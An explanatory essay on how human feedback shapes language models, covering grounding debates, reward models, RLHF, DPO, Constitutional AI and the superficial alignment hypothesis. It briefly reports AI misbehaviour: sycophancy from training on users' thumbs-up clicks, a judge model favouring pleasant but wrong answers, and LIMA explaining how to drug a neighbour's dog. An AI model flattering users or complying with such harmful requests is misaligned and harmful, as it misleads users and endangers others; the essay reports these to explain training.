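# Human feedback in post-training as a source of grounding and social knowledge for language models

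## What might a model trained only on text lack?

Developers usually train large language models, which are programs that produce text, in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of human writing, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Much of the material for post-training comes from people, who write example answers, choose between answers or react to the model's responses. Researchers disagree about what this human feedback contributes, and the answer depends on what a model fails to learn from prediction alone. Feedback may do little more than make the model's responses more polite and helpful, with nearly all of its knowledge already learned from text. Or it may supply something that no amount of text contains, such as a link between words and the things they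 stand for, or a sense of how people expect others to behave.

A base model is trained to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to estimate a probability for every token that could come next. It then compares the estimate with the token that actually follows and adjusts its internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context. After many repetitions, words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together. The model also picks up a great deal of grammar, style and factual knowledge, because all of these help with prediction.

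A model trained only on text, called a base model, does not pick up the habit of answering questions. It continues a text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question or a line from a thriller. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, told GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that a bear was chasing them and that they had only some sticks. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Newer base models have the same problem. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked base models to list four properties that a word brings to mind and gave them one example to follow. More than half of the outputs were not usable lists. Three worked examples fixed this for two small models, but two larger ones from Google's Gemma 3 family still failed. These failures show that a base model is hard to question, but they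 do not show whether it lacks knowledge.

### Reasons to think text is not enough

An influential argument for a deeper lack predates language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown words, so the reader never reaches what any of them mean. The task is difficult for a person who already speaks another language, though cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for a person to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. A machine that has only symbols is in this second position.

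Harnad's solution is to ground some words in the senses. Someone who can recognize horses by sight, and tell them from mules and donkeys, can connect the word "horse" to something other than more words. Combinations of such words can then define new ones, so a person who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) formalized this idea by treating a dictionary as a network of words joined by definitions. Because the definitions are circular, nobody can learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone, but a reader who learns a kernel of words elsewhere can learn all the rest from them. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, put the necessary minimum at around 1,000 words. On this account, a model trained only on text lacks just a small set of grounded words, but more text would not supply that grounding.

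Harnad (1990) criticized software that manipulates discrete symbols by explicit rules. A base model instead computes with vectors, which are not arbitrary in the way a written word's shape is, since they reflect how people use words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) accepts this difference but points out that Harnad's worry still applies, because orderly relations among vectors do not by themselves connect the vector for "dog" to actual dogs.

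Bender and Koller applied their version of the argument directly to language models. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, then meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I* containing the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use *e* to evoke *i*. Understanding is getting from *e* to *i*. They argue that training data consisting only of expressions do not carry enough signal to learn *M*, however much data there is.

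"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates what a model trained only on text might lack with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is excellent at spotting patterns, and it eventually cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected the words "rope" or "coconut" with anything, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which had followed similar messages before. When a bear attacks and the islander begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Its earlier replies had seemed meaningful because the islander, a cooperative listener, supplied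 the meaning.

Bender and Koller's story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about performance, and the prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. This does not quite refute Bender and Koller, because their thesis covered only systems trained solely to predict strings, and the assistants people now question have also been through post-training. Bender and Koller also granted that a model could learn meaning from richer data, such as records of dialogue that mark whether the exchange succeeded, even by signs as slight as eye gaze. More awkwardly for their thesis, they conceded that public collections of computer code include unit tests, which pair a program's input with the output it should give, so a learner able to recognize the tests would get some evidence of what programs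 do. Ordinary prose has equivalents, such as questions with answers and misunderstandings that somebody soon clears up, so it is not obvious that a large collection of real text is ever "only form".

A third argument puts less weight on reference and more on experience. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) describes five widening "World Scopes" a learner might draw on: a curated body of text, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. It asks whether an orange is more like a baseball or more like a banana. Internet text may show that oranges and baseballs both roll, and sight adds how easily each deforms. Handling them shows that the orange and the baseball have similar weight and texture and suit similar hand movements, while the orange and the banana both have a peel and can be eaten. Even endless video probably wouldn't settle whether a ceramic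 or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because a viewer has never thrown one. Similarly, a toddler learns the effect of saying "You're so lame!" by saying it to someone. The paper's slogans are that nobody can learn language from the radio, from a television, or alone.

Bisk and colleagues also predicted diminishing returns from text-only training. That prediction has not held up well, but their points about social life do not depend on it. They objected that generating text and then scoring it separates utterances from their effects on other people, and that labels crowd workers agree on leave out the speaker's status, role and intention. Both objections apply to much post-training, where a paid rater reads an answer whose consequences would have fallen on someone else.

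### The case that text already carries the world

People write about things they have experienced, so their writing depends on how those things are. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training on text therefore gives a model indirect causal links to the world. These links run through other people, but nearly everyone also knows about quarks and ancient cities only from books, diagrams and testimony. They also cite research on board games, in which models trained only to predict legal moves formed internal states that encode the position on the board and affect which move comes next. The models were never shown a board, but tracking one was useful for prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière are cautious about how far this extends beyond tidy, rule-bound domains, and they concede that a model's total dependence on other people's reports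 is a substantial difference from the biological case.

Harnad rejects the comparison with testimony. A blind person learns a lot about color from sighted people, but does so by connecting their words to other words learned through touch, hearing and action. A text-only model has learned no words that way, and Harnad holds that a system cannot get all of its contact with the world secondhand. The disagreement is over whether a causal chain through other people is enough to make a word refer to apples, or whether the system itself must be able to recognize and handle an apple. Benchmark scores cannot settle this. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits to being surprised by what the models can do but still denies that ChatGPT understands. The paper suggests that regularities inherent in language, which emerge only at enormous scale, help ChatGPT perform so much better than anyone expected.

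Experiments can address the more modest question of how closely a model's picture of a concept resembles a person's. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used, and checked whether a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of weaker agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales such as emotional arousal, 4 of 24 on sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on scales of bodily movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual scales. The models are old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini), but Bisk and colleagues would have predicted that models would resemble people less on sensory scales than on emotional ones, and least on movement.

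Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 newer models for free associations to abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the responses into four kinds (sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social content, and word association) and compared the mix for each of 293 words with the human mix. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model reached about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models relied too much on word associations and too little on emotion. Yet when the researchers asked them directly to rate words on similar dimensions, the best model came within about 0.1 of human agreement, so the models have much of this information but don't use it unprompted.

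Post-training does not appear to help with this. Under identical prompts, the base version of Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.45 and the tuned version 0.36. The smallest Gemma model tested this way scored 0.41 before tuning and 0.37 after. Chlapanis and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference, because the worked examples that a base model needs also steer its answers. Resembling human concepts is separate from referring to things. For example, someone born without a sense of smell would rate "rose" oddly but still be talking about roses.

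### Five meanings of "grounding"

Much of this dispute uses one word, "grounding", for several relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city of Paris |
| Sensorimotor | A word and stored perceptions or movements | "Football" and the feel of kicking a ball |
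| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried male" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they are saying | Asking someone to repeat a garbled sentence |
| Epistemic | A statement and a store of information | A diagnostic program consulting its medical rules |

They argue that only referential grounding offers a way off Harnad's merry-go-round, because the other four kinds tie representations to further representations, whose own connection to the world still needs explaining. This applies even to sensorimotor grounding, since something must also make a stored image of a dog an image *of* a dog. Harnad would answer that the ability to recognize and handle the dog is the connection. Either way, a model could have one of the five kinds and lack the others. A chatbot that looks up the weather has epistemic grounding but may be very bad at noticing that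 it has misunderstood which city the user meant. The word "grounding" is therefore of little use unless the kind is specified. A plainer name for the communicative kind is "conversational grounding", the work speakers do to establish that they understand each other.

### Three kinds of social knowledge

Social knowledge can be divided in a similar way. Suppose a friend invites people to dinner at seven. A guest may know that arriving at half past eight would be rude, which is knowledge of a social norm, a shared expectation about what is appropriate. The guest may also know that most of this group arrives at twenty past seven, which is knowledge of what people actually do. And if the message reads "come Friday" and two Fridays are possible, a sensible guest uses a third ability, skill at cooperating with a conversation partner, and asks which Friday the friend means. Someone can be strong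 in one of these and weak in another. For example, an etiquette writer may be bad at predicting what real guests will do.

A model probably learns norms, ordinary conduct and cooperation unequally well from text. Advice columns and complaints spell out norms at length. Ordinary conduct is described less often because, as Bisk and colleagues observe, people tend not to write down what they assume everyone can see. A base model reads many conversations in which people resolve misunderstandings, but it never has to resolve one itself during training.

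Human feedback could add to any of the three, and it reaches a model in three ways. People write demonstrations, which are example answers that developers train the model to imitate. Paid raters compare answers and produce preference labels, each recording that one answer was better than another. Users react in conversation by correcting the model, complaining, rephrasing a request or saying thanks, and developers can train on those reactions too. By Bender and Koller's standard, a demonstration is arguably just more form, though someone chose it with care, while a label or a reaction pairs the words with a person's response to them.

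## How does a human judgment change a model?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Human feedback makes some answers more probable and others less so, and demonstrations and preference labels do this through different calculations. For example, OpenAI used both to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

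Training programs on human judgments is an older idea than chatbots. Some goals are hard to write down as a formula but easy for a person to recognize. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern method to a 2017 paper on this problem by Christiano and colleagues, who had people compare short clips of a program playing Atari video games. A second program learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and its predictions became the score that the first program was trained to raise. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and other researchers soon used it to improve summaries. InstructGPT extended it to the wide mix of requests that OpenAI's customers sent, and OpenAI then trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

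### Imitating an example answer

Demonstrations are the simplest kind of feedback. InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers to prompts that came partly from customers and partly from the contractors themselves, about 13,000 prompts in all. They had to guess what each customer wanted, and they skipped requests that were too unclear. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. If *x* is the prompt, *y* is the written answer and π is the model, the imitation loss is

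L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum includes the tokens of the answer but not those of the prompt, because developers want the model to learn to answer questions, not to write them. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training mostly changes the model where the person wrote tokens it had given a low probability. Developers also put markers around each turn of a conversation to show who is speaking and where an answer ends.

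Post-training corrects a base model's tendency to simply continue a text. Lambert gave a large base model from Meta the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeding. A model with full post-training gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

The imitation loss is a rough measure of what people want. It counts every token equally, so an unusual adjective can matter as much as a wrong fact. Each demonstration also shows the model one good answer, but not which other answers would be bad. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the demonstrations, their model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen. They still trained it for 16 passes because people's ratings of its answers kept improving.

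### Turning choices into scores

It is usually easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one. OpenAI therefore showed contractors four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from the model trained on demonstrations, and asked them to rank the answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

A ranking is not yet something a model can learn from by itself, because training will produce new answers that nobody has ranked. Developers solve this by training a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They take a language model, remove the part that predicts the next token, and put in its place a part that outputs a single number. To connect this number to people's choices they use a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

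P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores. A higher score doesn't mean that an answer is good, since a rater may well have chosen the less bad of two wrong answers.

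The reward model starts with poor scores and improves them by reducing this loss on each pair, where A is the answer the rater chose:

L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

In the example above, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, and it changes both by more if the rater made the less expected choice, B. Over many pairs, the scores settle where the predicted percentages fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

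The formula assumes that every answer has one underlying quality and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (This is a different quantity from the 73% above. Two raters who each independently preferred A with a probability of 73% would agree only about 61% of the time.) A reward model can't distinguish disagreements caused by carelessness from those caused by raters wanting different things, so it learns a compromise in both cases.

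The compromise carried over to other people, at least within this group. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the new contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had been trained on. However, all the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues state that the result reflects the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not "human values" in general.

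### Raising the score without drifting too far

In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the RLHF stage proper, the reward model took the place of the raters. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable. No person labeled anything in this stage, so human judgments influenced these answers only through the reward model's predictions of how a rater would have judged them.

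That guess is reliable only for answers similar to the ones raters saw. If training simply chased the highest score, the model could drift toward strange text that the reward model happened to overrate, or give the same high-scoring answer over and over. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the model trained on demonstrations. Writing π₀ for the starting model, the goal is to maximize

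average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over the answers the new model would give. It is zero if the model has not changed. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes change. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one allows larger changes that raise the score.

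This goal has an exact solution, which shows clearly what feedback does to a model. Dividing everything by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of

log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − r(x, y) / β

The two terms combine into one logarithm, with π on top and π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) underneath. The lower part is nearly a set of probabilities, but it may not add up to one, so divide it by its total over all answers, *Z*(*x*). The quantity to minimize is now the divergence between π and this new set of probabilities, plus a term that does not depend on π at all. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two sets match. The best possible model is therefore

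π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one.

Suppose a user asks the model to put a dinner in the calendar for "Friday", which could mean either of two dates. The starting model guesses a date 90% of the time and asks which Friday 10% of the time. The reward model gives guessing a score of 0 and asking a score of 2. With β = 1, the weight for guessing stays at 0.9 and the weight for asking becomes 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the model asks about 45% of the time.

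| β | Probability of guessing | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Even if raters strongly prefer the question, the trained model might still guess more often than not, because guessing was so common to begin with. The final behavior depends on both what people rewarded and what the model already tended to do. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

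Real models rarely give a possible answer a probability of exactly zero. In the formula, an answer that starts at one in a million can still become as likely as a very common one if its reward is higher by about 14 times β. In practice, though, reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, and the model may never produce such a rare one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding small models for producing a particular movie quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model that started with a probability of about 3.5% made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

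Clay and colleagues found that models could learn the quotation even from a negligible starting probability if the reward also gave partial credit for answers that came closer to it, since each near miss made a nearer one more likely. A reward model trained on preferences is similar because it scores every answer, not only perfect ones. It can lead a model to answers that the model would hardly ever have given before, but only if it scores the intermediate answers correctly. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new knowledge or brings out what it already had.

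The change was large for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the biggest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Demonstrations alone accounted for part of the gain, and preference labels added more. Because the training also aimed to satisfy contractors' preferences, these results partly reflect how well the model learned to please contractors. Other results are harder to explain this way. For example, when a task required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT added invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

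Training also made the model worse at some tasks, including certain reading comprehension tests and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. The penalty on divergence had not been enough to protect abilities that the contractors' prompts seldom required.

### Skipping the reward model

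RLHF as OpenAI practiced it needs several models at once and constant generation of new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, DPO, by reading the exact solution backward. If the best model follows from the rewards, then the rewards can be recovered from the best model. Taking the logarithm of the solution and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

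The awkward part is *Z*(*x*), which is a sum over every possible answer and is far too long to calculate. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model, the starting model and the rater's choice of A over B:

L = −log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

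In the calendar example, with β = 1, the probability of asking rose from 0.10 to 0.45, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.5. The probability of guessing fell from 0.90 to 0.55, which gives about −0.5. The difference is 2, the same as the gap between the two rewards. Someone who had only the model before and after training could work out that the reward favored asking by 2 points, and that raters would therefore choose it about 88% of the time. This is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model".

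DPO trains on the labeled pairs, making A more probable and B less probable relative to the starting model. The adjustment is largest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order and shrinks once the order is right. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO matched or beat PPO in their tests on summarization, single-turn dialogue and sentiment control, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

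DPO has since become common because it is simple and needs less compute, but it has some drawbacks compared with PPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce it by making both less probable, as long as B falls further. The lost probability then goes to other answers that no rater has looked at. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed collection of answers, while PPO keeps collecting scores on what the model currently writes. Lambert interprets the comparisons as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but adds that the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of method.

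### How much can one comparison tell a model?

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable. When one answer has a 73% chance of being chosen, learning the choice provides about 0.84 bits on average. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs but at most about 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from the others. For example, if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C. Even if InstructGPT's contractors had ranked nine answers for every one of the 33,000 prompts, all their choices would fit in a file of about 76 kilobytes.

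A written demonstration carries much more information than a comparison between answers. A 200-token answer carries 200 bits if the model gave each token a probability of one half, and more if the probabilities were lower. However, most of this information is about wording that the writer could easily have changed. A comparison concerns a difference between answers that the model might really give, and it also provides an example of what to avoid.

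A preference label is a single bit that records which answer a rater chose, but not why. If the rater prefers an answer that is longer, friendlier and more accurate than its rival, the label is the same whichever of these qualities decided the choice. To separate their effects, a reward model needs many pairs in which the qualities don't all occur together. If longer answers are usually also better in its training data, it may learn to reward length. Nearly all the text in a comparison also comes from the model, and the person adds only the choice. Preference labels can therefore provide a lot of information about which of a model's habits people like, but very little new factual information.

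### Where people's judgments enter in 2026

InstructGPT's three stages still describe what the methods do, but people now supply less of the training data. According to Lambert, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. The scale has also changed. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million example answers (mostly written by other AI models), about a million preference pairs, and about 10,000 problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert considers AI models better than most human writers at producing example answers in bulk for ordinary requests. People still matter for the hardest problems, choosing what to train on, and establishing which answers are correct.

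The companies with the most widely used models combine many sources in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. For one update, the last of these included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Deciding how much each signal counts is also a human judgment, and it affects every answer the model gives.

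Some recent training methods add another step between the rater and the final model. Developers train separate specialist models, for example in mathematics and programming, and then train the final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the final model writes. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten such specialists. A rater's preference may shape a specialist and reach the final model only as a slight change in the token probabilities it learns to match.

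**AI raters and written principles.** The best-known way to replace human labels is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write principles, such as a rule against encouraging violence. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, sometimes several times. Developers use the final version as a demonstration. For preference labels, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices have the same format as a human rater's, so the reward model's loss and the later training steps can stay the same.

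The list has since grown into *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), published in January, which runs to more than 35,000 tokens by the count in *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the document moves from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles but keeps some absolute bans, including one on helping with bioweapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in a link post on *Claude's new constitution* (skybrian, 2026), Claude itself uses the document to write training conversations, write responses that fit its values, and rank possible responses.

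OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI released it in 2024 and still updates it. The company has also trained reasoning models, starting with o1, to consult its written safety policies while working out an answer. Outsiders can read such documents and compare them with what a model does, but Lambert points out that they cannot see how much effort a company puts into making the model follow them.

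A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a single prompt. It is useful because general principles are of little help in deciding, for example, whether a particular chemistry answer is complete. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, while its softer principles cover clear organization and engaging language. A judge model checks an answer against each item, and the results become the reward. This gives the trained model more detail than a bare preference does, since an answer with four artifacts loses credit for that specific fault.

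Experts can write rubrics, but there may be many thousands of prompts, so developers often have a language model write the rubrics instead. One set of instructions for science questions includes a reference answer and requires the model to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria, including some for common mistakes. Humans may then contribute only the instructions and the reference answer, and a poor reference answer will produce a poor rubric without anyone noticing.

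For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, run code against tests, or confirm that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter *g*. Lambert calls training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and it accounts for a growing share of the computing power that companies use for post-training. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer, but people still choose the problems and decide what counts as solving them. The same idea extends to rewards that a model receives for acting in a wider environment.

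These methods differ in what a person does and in what judges each new answer during training:

| Method | What a person supplies | What judges a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | An example answer | Nothing: the model imitates the example |
| Preference labels | A choice between answers | A reward model, or the DPO loss |
| Rubrics | Criteria for one prompt, or instructions for writing them | A judge model |
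| Written principles | A document that covers many prompts | An AI rater |
| Automatic checks | A problem and a test of success | A program |

What a model can learn from people depends most on whether they give feedback on specific answers or write a principle once. A rater who chooses between two replies to a grieving user has read both, so the choice can reflect a coldness in one that the rater could not have described beforehand. Preference learning was attractive in the first place because it can use judgments that people cannot spell out. A written principle such as "be compassionate" covers millions of conversations at almost no extra cost, and other people can read it and object to it. But its author has not seen the replies, so an AI rater has to decide what compassion requires in each case.

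That AI rater learned what compassion looks like mostly from text, and then from its own post-training. When developers replace human raters with principles, they rely on one model's social knowledge to teach the next model. This may work very well where that knowledge is good, but where it is wrong, the errors are likely to be consistent. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Careless mistakes by different people tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but a mistaken idea doesn't cancel out when one AI rater applies it to every label.

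By Bender and Koller's standard, a written principle is also closer to a demonstration than to a preference label, because it does not record how anyone responded to the model's writing. People still respond to the results, however. Anthropic, for example, has described researchers closely checking how each trait they train into Claude changes its behavior. The researchers revise the document or the training data in response, so their feedback reaches the model only through the changes they decide to make.

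## Does post-training add knowledge or bring out what is already there?

The exact solution for RLHF shows that training on a reward reweights answers the model could already give. Post-training as a whole might still do more, because demonstrations can contain facts the model has never read, and many small changes in probability can add up to a new skill. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued that it does very little more. They named their view the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. ("Alignment" here only means turning a base model into an assistant.)

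If post-training mainly brings out what a model already knows, a few good demonstrations should be enough. Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by training a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference labels. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers compared the answers of different models to 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

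LIMA's demonstrations each contained one question and one answer, and in longer conversations 15 of its 42 replies failed. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, only 1 of 46 replies failed. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it had probably learned most of this from pretraining. The demonstrations also taught LIMA to be helpful, but they did not reliably teach it when to refuse. Only 13 showed how to decline a harmful request, and LIMA gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 malicious prompts. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended Benadryl and explained how to give it.

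Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the same pattern within individual answers. They had a tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how highly the base version ranked each token the tuned model chose, given the prompt and the answer so far. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In one example, the key fact, "Chihuahua", was already the base model's first choice. Lin and colleagues also found that a prompt with three examples in an assistant's style could make a strong base model answer about as well as its tuned counterpart.

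Counting tokens can make a change look smaller than it is, because the base model in this test always continues from words that the tuned model wrote. If the tuned model starts a reply with "Which", the base model will easily complete the question "Which Friday do you mean?", even if it would have guessed a date on its own. Nearly every token then counts as unchanged, although the user gets a question instead of a guess. Stylistic words such as "Sorry" also often determine whether the user gets any help.

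### Do more examples keep helping?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that Zhou and colleagues had mostly tested chat, where style matters a lot. They trained base models on growing sets of demonstrations for mathematics, programming, following instructions and answering questions that take several steps. Accuracy kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

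P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. The law can't hold forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but accuracy did not suddenly plateau after a thousand examples.

They also trained one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the math copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84% of the time and the math copy's less than 1% of the time. Evidently, a judge can reward a pleasant, chatty answer and overlook that it is wrong. This weakens the evidence from LIMA, which also came largely from asking people which answer they preferred.

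The mistakes followed a similar pattern. After about 100 demonstrations, the models had nearly stopped making formatting errors, but their reasoning errors kept falling with thousands more. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had, so the result doesn't show that the demonstrations taught them new mathematics.

Newer base models may also have less left to learn from post-training. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, trained one copy of a small Qwen3 base model on 3,468 demonstrations and another on the far larger Tülu 3 collection. The larger collection raised the score for following precise instructions from 57.5% to 71.7% but lowered the school math score from 83.6% to 80.7%. Developers now often include worked problems and instructions in pretraining, so the boundary between pretraining and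 post-training is less clear than the hypothesis assumes.

### How much information does a task need?

Part of the dispute came from vague terms. Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so their supporters and critics could test different claims. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a quantity. The complexity of a task *T* at performance δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it:

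C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved school math problems from scratch would have to be very long, since it would need to handle English as well as arithmetic. It can be much shorter if it may call a trained model whose internal numbers θ do not count toward the program's length. C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest program that works without the model, and the conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that may call it. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many useful tasks C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small.

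Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the shortest that reached each score. Some contained a prompt, others compressed training examples, and others a small set of changes to the model. The recorded lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist.

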